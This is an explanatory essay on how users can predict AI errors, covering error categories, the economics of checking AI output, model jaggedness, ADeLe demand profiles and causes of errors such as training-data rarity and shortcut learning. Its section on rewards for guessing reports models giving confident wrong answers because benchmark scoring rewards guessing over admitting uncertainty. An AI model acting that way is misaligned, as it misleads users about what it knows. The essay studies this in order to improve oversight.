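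Both measures rely on everyone agreeing which questions belong to the category. Suppose instead that a user recognises 80% of the members and mistakenly flags 10% of the other questions. They flag 48 members and 94 non-members, or 142 questions. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether the system is right, the flagged questions include 24 errors from the category and 7 from outside it. About 31 of the 142, or 22%, are therefore errors. That is better than the 10% from checking at random, but well below the 50% they would expect from the error ratio.

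This user finds about as many errors as somebody who applies the category perfectly (31 against 30), but because of their mistakes they check 142 questions instead of 60. The extra checking comes mainly from false flags, because far more questions are outside the category than inside it.

### When errors become rare

Now suppose the developer improves the system so that it gets only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong, 4 of them in the category. Coverage falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the error ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.07 (4/56). Someone who applies the category perfectly must now check 15 questions for each error they find, up from two.

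| | Questions checked | Errors among them | Checks per error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **100 errors in 1,000** | | | |
| Category applied perfectly | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Category applied with mistakes | 142 | 31 | 4.6 |
| Everything checked | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| **20 errors in 1,000** | | | |
| Category applied perfectly | 60 | 4 | 15 |
| Category applied with mistakes | 142 | 4.8 | 30 |
| Everything checked | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

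Most of the increase would have happened even if the category had kept its share of the errors. With coverage still at 0.30, it would contain 6 errors, and the user would check ten questions to find each one. The category is still informative after the improvement, since the system is more than three times as likely to be wrong on a question in it as on the average question. But the user now sees 14 correct answers for every wrong one, and may conclude that the warning is out of date.

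Whether 15 checks are worth making depends on what an error costs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula for the net benefit of checking an AI system's answer:

(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × φ × (*V* × *p*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>w</sub>) − *C*<sub>v</sub>

Here 1 − *p*<sub>a</sub> is the chance that the system is wrong, and φ is the chance that the check catches the error. If it does, the person redoes the task at a cost of *C*<sub>w</sub> and gets it right with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>. *V* is the value of having a right answer instead of a wrong one, and *C*<sub>v</sub> is the cost of the check.

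Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and redoing the task costs $50 and succeeds 90% of the time. Before the system improved, checking a question in the category paid off if a right answer was worth at least $70 more than a wrong one. For a question outside the category, the threshold was about $150. After the improvement, the thresholds rose to about $160 for questions in the category and $460 for those outside it.

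The category affects which questions are worth checking only when the stakes fall between its two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, no question is worth checking, and above the higher one, every question is. If a right answer is worth $100 more than a wrong one, the user should have checked only the questions in the category before the improvement, and should check none after it. If the difference is $300, the user should have checked all 1,000 questions before, and should now check only the 60 in the category. Rarer errors therefore make the category useless for cheap mistakes but can make it useful for more expensive ones.

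In medicine and law, a mistake often costs far more than both thresholds. A missed cancer or an invented court case can do thousands of dollars' worth of harm, so by this calculation a doctor or lawyer should check every answer that could lead to one. The category can still show them where to check more thoroughly. Stringham and colleagues similarly say that an error ratio of 0.33, which might seem too low to bother users with, could deserve attention in medical diagnosis. They add that even lower ratios may be needed to pick out the rare failures of a very accurate model.

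The person who checks a system's work may not be the one who bears the cost of its mistakes. In an example where a mistake costs an employer $10,000 but the employee only $100, the employee has no reason to check anything once the system has improved. Huang and colleagues show that even a small increase in a system's accuracy can make a worker stop checking.

If an employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer, the bonus has to grow as errors become rare, because checking only increases the chance of earning it when the system is wrong. Suppose a check costs the worker $5 and catches 80% of errors. Ignoring the cost of redoing the task, the bonus must be at least $12.50 if half the answers are wrong, and about $94 if one in fifteen is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on how accurate the final work is, the cost of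 keeping people checking grows without limit as the system approaches perfection.

A good error category reduces this problem by concentrating the errors. After the improvement, the bonus would have to be about $370 for questions outside the category, four times as much as for questions inside it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly found that organisations benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then focus their checking where it is needed.

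So far the example has assumed that a check catches 80% of errors however rare they are. Studies of other search tasks suggest that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, but the disease was so rare among the hospital's patients that only about 1% of all the images showed it. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

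The two settings also differed in other ways, since one was real work and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists should have cared more about patients they believed were real. If the detection rate fell by the same amount among people checking AI answers, they would have to check 21 members of the category instead of 17 for each error they caught.

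The evidence on rare AI errors is more direct but weaker. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI system drew a box around what was supposed to be the T. Sometimes the image had no T and the box was around another shape, so participants could spot the error by looking inside the box. They spotted almost all of these errors when the system was right half the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and in a larger follow-up with accuracies from 70% to 90%, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

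A category might also help people pay attention, since it raises the share of errors among the answers they check, from 2% to 7% in the example. Neither study tested whether a rise this small would make people more alert.

### Precise categories and memorable ones

The obvious way to improve a category is to narrow it. Suppose the 60 questions in the original example all involve counting objects in a photo, and 24 of the 30 errors occur on the 30 questions whose photos show more than six objects, some of them overlapping. The system gets 80% of the questions in this narrower category wrong, compared with half of those in the wider one. The narrower category has a coverage of 0.24 and an error ratio of 4.

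A user gains much less from the narrower category than the error ratio suggests. If they again recognise 80% of its members and wrongly flag 10% of the other questions, they flag 121 questions and find about 27 errors. That is 22% of the flagged questions, the same share as for the wider category, and they catch fewer errors in total. If the extra conditions make members harder to recognise and the user spots only half of them, the share drops to about 18%.

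Precision helps people who rarely flag the wrong questions. At a false-flag rate of 2%, errors make up 48% of the questions flagged under the narrow category, compared with 38% under the wide one. A specialist who knows the material may achieve this rate. But some participants in the user study by Stringham and colleagues seem to have applied the descriptions they had learned to questions that didn't clearly fit.

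Bansal and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that a simpler error boundary may also be noisier. The category "counting objects in a photo" is easy to remember partly because it ignores the details that separate the errors from the correct answers. Including those details can mean replacing one wide category with several narrow ones, which gives people more to learn. Stringham and colleagues point out that, on one set of school mathematics problems, a user would need to learn one category for GPT-4o but five for GPT-3.5.

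Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a slightly more complex boundary if a scratchpad recorded and summarised the errors they had seen. A user with such a list doesn't have to remember that overlapping objects cause errors, but they still have to notice that the mugs in a new photo overlap.

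## Do the subject and difficulty of a task predict failure?

The most obvious error categories, subject (such as chemistry) and level of difficulty (such as "problems for specialists"), may not match the errors that AI systems make. This is because many AI systems are *jagged*, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses form a different pattern from people's.

### Two assignments for consultants

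*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, helped popularise this idea with a field experiment on GPT-4. The results first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026.

In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to invent and launch a product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

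The other assignment was a brand strategy case, which the researchers chose to be too hard for GPT-4. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. According to Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the crucial clue in the notes, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

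Most consultants could solve the case without help, so they couldn't have predicted from its difficulty that GPT-4 would fail. They couldn't have predicted it from the subject either, since both assignments resembled their daily work. A category such as "cases where the interviews change the answer suggested by the figures" might have been more useful, but consultants would have had to read the interviews closely to recognise such a case, which is much of the work of solving it.

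The researchers picked the case because GPT-4 did badly on it, so the results don't show how often consultants meet such cases or which cases current models fail on. The experiment also measured team accuracy, not whether consultants could predict failure. Some consultants may have considered whether GPT-4 was reliable here and judged wrongly, while others may never have considered it.

### When difficulty is a good guide

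Researchers disagree about how strongly AI errors are related to how difficult people find a task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the consultants' experiment as evidence that the tasks AI can automate don't match the tasks people find easy. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's errors and AI systems' errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty.

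A 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Romero and colleagues, tested models on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where an experimenter can adjust the difficulty directly. As the difficulty rose, the models' success rate fell along an S-shaped curve. Another group, METR, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, such as a software engineer, and finds a curve of the same shape. Such a curve approaches 100% on the easiest tasks but never reaches it, so a model can still fail an easy task even where difficulty is a good guide.

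These results seem to conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that ChatGPT in 2023 missed easy school mathematics questions about as often as hard ones. This may be because they measured difficulty by the percentage of adults who got each question wrong, and adults get questions wrong for many reasons. Some may have forgotten what a prime number is, for example, which a language model is unlikely to do. Adding digits to a sum, however, makes it harder for both people and models. The result also depends on the model, since Bard was more likely to miss the questions that more adults got wrong.

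*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on much harder material. Its 405 questions each describe how researchers set up an experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and ask what they found. All the experiments come from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with web search turned off so they couldn't look up the results. Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%, compared with about 20% for specialists working in their own subfields.

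The models and the specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were, how hard each question was, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible to predict and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave.

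Sehwag and colleagues then sorted the models' answers by the specialists' ratings. The models did better on the questions that specialists had rated as easier and more feasible, so the specialists' ratings predicted the models' errors better than the models' own reports did.

The question format may explain part of this agreement. Models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on those that asked for a number. If specialists also found multiple-choice questions easier, their ratings would correlate with the models' accuracy even if they knew nothing about which experiments are predictable.

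The ratings are also hard to use. Only someone who knows the subfield can give them, and specialists usually don't need a model to answer the questions they rate most feasible. At most a fifth of the questions can have had the top rating, if specialists answered 80% of those correctly, at least 5% of the others, and 20% overall. So for most questions, a specialist's rating would be a reason not to rely on the model.

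Difficulty therefore seems to predict errors in addition, anagrams, software tasks of different lengths and forecasts of experiments. These findings all compare harder and easier versions of a similar task. Difficulty is a less reliable predictor across different kinds of task. Most people would find it easier to count mugs in a photo than to solve a competition mathematics problem, but the models that Kelly and colleagues tested did better in mathematics than in vision.

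### Splitting difficulty into separate demands

A question can be hard because it requires specialist knowledge or careful reasoning, or because it is long. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates such demands separately. The ratings for each question form its *demand profile*.

ADeLe uses 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover mental skills, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of everyday life, the natural sciences, the applied sciences, the social sciences and humanities, and formal subjects such as mathematics. The other two cover *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it.

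Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions for every level. In one puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Volume is a separate measure because a task can become harder without requiring more skill. For example, if a model gets simple additions right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten additions in an exercise right about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). Another measure, *unguessability*, accounts for lucky guesses and is 75% for a question with four options.

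Rating thousands of questions would take people a long time, so the researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

The next step is to measure a model's abilities on the same scales. The researchers run the model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of one demand, such as knowledge of natural science. At each level, they leave out any question that makes a greater demand of another kind, because the model might fail it for some other reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which they call a *characteristic curve*. In a standard form, the chance of success at demand level *d* is

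*p*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*d* − *a*)</sup>)

*a* is the model's *ability*, the level at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, had an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 of the questions.

A model with an ability of 4.3 will still fail some tasks at level 4 and below, and how many depends on *k*, the steepness of its curve. If *k* were 1, the model would succeed 79% of the time at level 3, and a user who wanted a 90% chance of success would have to stay at about level 2.1 or below. If *k* were 3, it would succeed 98% of the time at level 3, and the user could go up to about 3.6. Real curves for attention are steep, so the level of demand separates successes from failures quite well, while those for knowledge of the social sciences are flatter.

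A model's ability is more stable than its score on a benchmark. Llama's average on the natural science questions was 62%. If the benchmark's designers added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the average would drop below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same.

One can predict an error by comparing the model's abilities with the question's demands. In the researchers' example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough ability on three scales, but on the second its ability is 2 and the demand is 4. This shortfall predicts that the model will fail and explains why. Comparing the averages would instead suggest success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

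The profiles also show why the name of a subject can be a poor error category. One civil service examination is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on many other abilities. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second test is more demanding. A user who knows only that a model is good or bad at reasoning can't tell which result to expect.

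Across the 15 models in the study, which date from early 2025 or before, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step generally did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information, even when they were fairly small. "Questions that depend on specialist facts" may therefore be a good error category for a small reasoning model, even if it handles difficult logic puzzles well.

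### Predicting single cases

The researchers got their main results by training a *random forest* for each model, rather than by comparing profiles. A random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. This one takes a question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

They compared it with two other programs. One was also a random forest, but its input was a numerical summary of what the question's words mean, which roughly captures the topic. The other was a small language model that they trained to predict success from the full text.

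The measure of accuracy is the *AUROC*. If one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the program gives the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average score for every question. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
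| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full text of the question | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Meanings of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The demand ratings did no better than the full text on familiar tasks, where the program had trained on other questions of the same kind. They were more useful when the researchers held back whole tasks or benchmarks from the training. On new benchmarks, the probabilities based on demand ratings were also closer to the truth, off by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for those based on the full text.

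Predictions based on word meanings were slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, although they had worked well on familiar ones. The program may have learned that questions containing certain words were usually easy, and then been tested on a benchmark where similar words appeared in hard questions. A user could make the same mistake after watching a chatbot answer dozens of school chemistry questions, by expecting the same success with research chemistry.

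These scores probably overstate how well the programs would work for a user with a set of similar questions. The researchers tested the programs on a mix of tasks, from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so a program could score well partly by recognising which tasks are hard in general. It is harder to predict which of ten similar tax questions the model will get wrong.

Predictions were also less accurate for some of the stronger models. For GPT-4o, which answered 71% of all questions correctly, the AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% correctly, it was 0.85 and 0.71. The researchers think the main reason is that the set contains too few questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. They suggest extending the scales with more rubrics that would divide the current top level into levels 5 to 10+.

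Those results come from a March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the publication list on Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page. According to Microsoft's summary, GPT-5 is among the models that do better at reasoning, but performance still declines as the demands rise. The summary also gives the method's accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy is a different measure from AUROC and needs a different baseline. On the preprint's questions, always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would have been right 71% of the time.

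GPT-4o rates the question and a trained program turns the ratings into a probability, so no person predicts an error. The study provides good evidence that the demands are related to models' errors. It also provides some evidence that people can apply the rubrics, since the five raters agreed fairly well even before they discussed their ratings. It didn't test whether seeing a model's profile helps people predict its errors or decide when to use it.

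Eighteen scales with six levels each are also a lot to remember. The researchers found that six of the scales predicted errors almost as well as all eighteen, and six would be easier to remember. Alternatively, a chatbot could run the program in the background and display the probability next to the question, though this would give the user a score rather than a category.

### Measuring jaggedness

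ADeLe's scales describe what a question demands, but not how a model's abilities compare with people's. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the average human score, and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much people differ from one another:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

A *z* of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Because a model can be so far above people on some tasks that these would swamp everything else, any value above a limit such as 3 counts as 3, and any value below −3 counts as −3. The list of *z*-scores for a set of tasks is the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the list:

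*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)² )

*N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average *z*-score. The index is 0 for a model that is two standard deviations better than people at every task, and also for one that is two standard deviations worse at every task. Morris and colleagues would call both models smooth. People could judge which tasks are harder for a smooth model by using what they know about which tasks are harder for people.

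They illustrate the method with a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics *z* | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzle *z* | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
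| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better than the human average at the mathematics and clearly worse at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so its index is lower.

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between their *z*-scores, so the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 shows only that the gap between mathematics and visual puzzles narrowed. Adding a third task, such as writing or counting objects, could raise or lower either figure. Morris and colleagues present the numbers to illustrate the method and leave proper measurements to future research.

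The result also depends on the people in the comparison. The human mathematics scores come from entrants in an invitational competition, who are much better at mathematics than most people. Compared with average adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. If the puzzle scores stayed the same, the index would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models would look more jagged, though the newer one would still be smoother than the older one.

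Romero and colleagues compare AI and human abilities on a broader set of scales. They use a language model to estimate, based on real test results, what share of the world's population could answer questions at each of ADeLe's levels. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The comparison relies on the model's estimates for people who never took the tests, but it suggests one way projection may mislead. A person who knows a lot about law can usually reason about it too, and this may be less true of a chatbot.

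The profile is more useful than the index for predicting errors, because the index measures how uneven a model is but not where it is weak. Morris and colleagues discuss three kinds of task list for the profile. Lists of mental abilities have only around ten to twenty entries, but a user may struggle to connect an ability such as "memory" with their task. Lists of practical skills such as writing or coding are easier to apply but can be much longer. One standard list of work activities has 232 entries, and a European list of skills has about 14,000. Lists based on what people use AI for are more relevant, but they go out of date as people's habits change.

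They also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive. If the two differ, users may not know how to get good results from the model, or the benchmark may not represent their tasks. Either way, the comparison would show in which subjects people's mental models are wrong.

### Why averages hide the weak spots

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why a jagged system can be riskier to use than its average score suggests. He compares its knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks it can do correctly, and the planks between them sag more when the gap is longer. On the bridge in his example, gaps of 2 metres alternate with gaps of 8 metres, so the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short gaps and 80% on long ones. The average gap under their feet is

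0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Someone who can tolerate an average gap of up to 6 metres would think the bridge was safe from the engineer's figure of 5, but should stay off it. The two averages differ more as the gaps become more uneven. In Gans's full model, where the pylons are scattered at random, the average gap a walker experiences is twice the ordinary average.

If the walker can see the pylons, they can cross the short gaps and avoid the long ones. A good error category similarly lets people use a system for some tasks when they couldn't trust it with all of them. Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the average gap the walker faces to 3.4 metres, which is safe enough to cross without looking. The bridge would be just as uneven as before, because the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer gaps. Gans therefore expects knowledge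 of where a system fails to matter most when the system isn't yet good enough to use blindly.

Unlike someone crossing the bridge, who has to walk every metre, a chatbot user chooses what to ask. Users who avoid the chatbot's weak spots will see fewer errors than the bridge analogy suggests, but those who misjudge where the weak spots are may see more.

In a later version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans applies the argument to organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. A system will do worse in use than on the benchmark when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. He concludes that providers should report performance for each task category, so that organisations can calculate average performance for their own mix of tasks.

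Suppose a system is right 98% of the time when drafting letters, 90% when analysing data and 70% when reading charts. A benchmark with equal numbers of each task would give it 86%. A firm whose work is 80% letters, 10% data analysis and 10% charts should expect about 94%. A firm whose work is 80% charts, 10% letters and 10% data analysis should expect about 75%. Each firm needs the three separate figures to work this out, because the 86% average doesn't show how accuracy varies by task.

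The calculation assumes that a firm's charts are about as hard as the benchmark's. The 70% might be the average of a 95% success rate on simple bar charts and a 45% success rate on crowded ones, in equal numbers. A firm with only simple charts would then have little reason to double-check its results, while a firm with only crowded ones would get wrong results more than half the time. If the provider reported the success rate at each level of difficulty, each firm could tell which figure applied to it.

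## Do the causes of errors give better categories?

A category can describe where a system errs, such as "crowded charts", or why it errs. Describing the cause may help users in untested situations and suggest what to do about the error. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), people cooked several dishes from memory in a kitchen where the salt and sugar looked identical. They confused the two and also forgot ingredients. A reminder helps with forgotten ingredients, but someone who can't tell salt from sugar needs labels on the jars.

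Four causes can help users recognise and predict language models' errors: rarity in the training data, rewards for guessing, reliance on surface features, and agreement with the user.

### Rarity in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training also affects how models do other tasks. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words.

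They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whatever the number. But a shift of 13, which forum users choose for hiding spoilers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much better at decoding a shift of 13. In one example with a shift of 12, which is also rare, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

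The researchers varied how likely the answers were by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer)

If a model decodes the message perfectly, only one answer fits, so it doesn't matter how common that answer is. When decoding is imperfect, several answers remain possible, and the last term favours the most common one. Suppose the coded message fits the correct sentence three times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence is then more probable than the correct one, by ten to three.

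The effect was smaller in reasoning models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and from the second letters, a rare one. Rarity mattered again on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. These results are now two years old, and a model that can write and run a short decoding program may avoid the problem entirely.

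Rarity can also affect accuracy in tasks more common than decoding ciphers, such as stating facts. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) compared what models wrote about well-known and obscure rivers, disasters and cars. A Llama model's factual accuracy fell from 0.39 for well-known rivers to 0.15 for obscure ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 for disasters, but it hardly changed for cars. GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of popularity.

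Users can apply this category roughly, since anyone can tell that a village stream is more obscure than the Nile. But a local politician may be familiar to a user and rarely mentioned online. The rarity of an answer is even harder to judge. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" when there were 29. McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 is much more common in text than 29, a difference few users would think of.

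The most extreme case is a concept that doesn't exist. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six models treated made-up concepts as real 33.4% of the time when asked what the concepts meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether they existed. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar term could therefore first ask a model whether it exists. But the models' overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, and the models that were best at rejecting made-up concepts also tended to reject more real ones.

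### Rewards for guessing

Rarity can explain why a model lacks a fact, but not why it answers anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess in an exam. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

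Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. The first concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this fifth is also an estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement would be about somebody new. A birdwatcher can likewise expect to find new species soon if they have seen many species only once, but not if they have seen each species on their list dozens of times.

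A model that imitates the text faithfully will therefore state birthdays it has never seen about a fifth of the time. It has no way of knowing them, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *N* is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the text. If *s* is 20%, there are 100 million examples, and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

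This limit applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Developers then train it further, and it can learn to answer "I don't know", which makes δ larger. So the proof doesn't show that invented facts are inevitable in a finished chatbot.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the argument by changing how often facts appeared in training. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films, each naming two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found a relationship in the same direction when they trained larger language models on biographies. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although they didn't test it on a commercial chatbot.

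The argument doesn't cover facts that follow from a rule. For example, a model can learn to tell which of two numbers is larger even if it has never seen those numbers. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on materials science and gene regulation. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once also made more correct discoveries. So in fields where regularities help a model guess well, going beyond the training data is not always a sign of error.

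This suggests a narrower category than "obscure facts", namely "obscure details that nobody could work out", such as a minor official's birthday. But that category would miss invented references, one of the best-known kinds of error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version of their argument, notes that books and articles usually appear many times online, in places such as publication lists and personal web pages. Models have often invented references anyway, and the paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

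The second part of the explanation is how developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

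If this account is right, rewarding "I don't know" should reduce guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a moderate reward of this kind to training significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues changed only the instructions. They gave four models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a statement that "I don't know" would earn half a point. The table shows correct answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions.

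| | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 |

All four models improved, so a user may get fewer wrong answers by stating the penalty for a mistake. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had refused to answer anything. The models were too confident even when the instructions discouraged guessing, so rewards for guessing during the test can't be the whole explanation.

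Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, suspect that models can't reliably distinguish their wrong answers from their correct ones. In the studies they reviewed, models' confidence separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of questions wrong. Reducing its error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers.

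Models also differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. On the knowledge test *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. "If it doesn't know, it will guess" was therefore a much better prediction for GPT-5 than for Haiku.

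### Reliance on surface features

*Shortcut learning* happens when a system relies on a feature that accompanies the correct answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. In *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photo contained a ruler. This was because rulers had often appeared in the training photos of malignant lesions.

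A doctor who knew about this shortcut could predict false alarms when a harmless lesion is next to a ruler and missed cancers when there is no ruler. Anyone can see whether a photo contains a ruler, but the shortcut itself is hard to discover. The people who trained the network didn't notice it at first.

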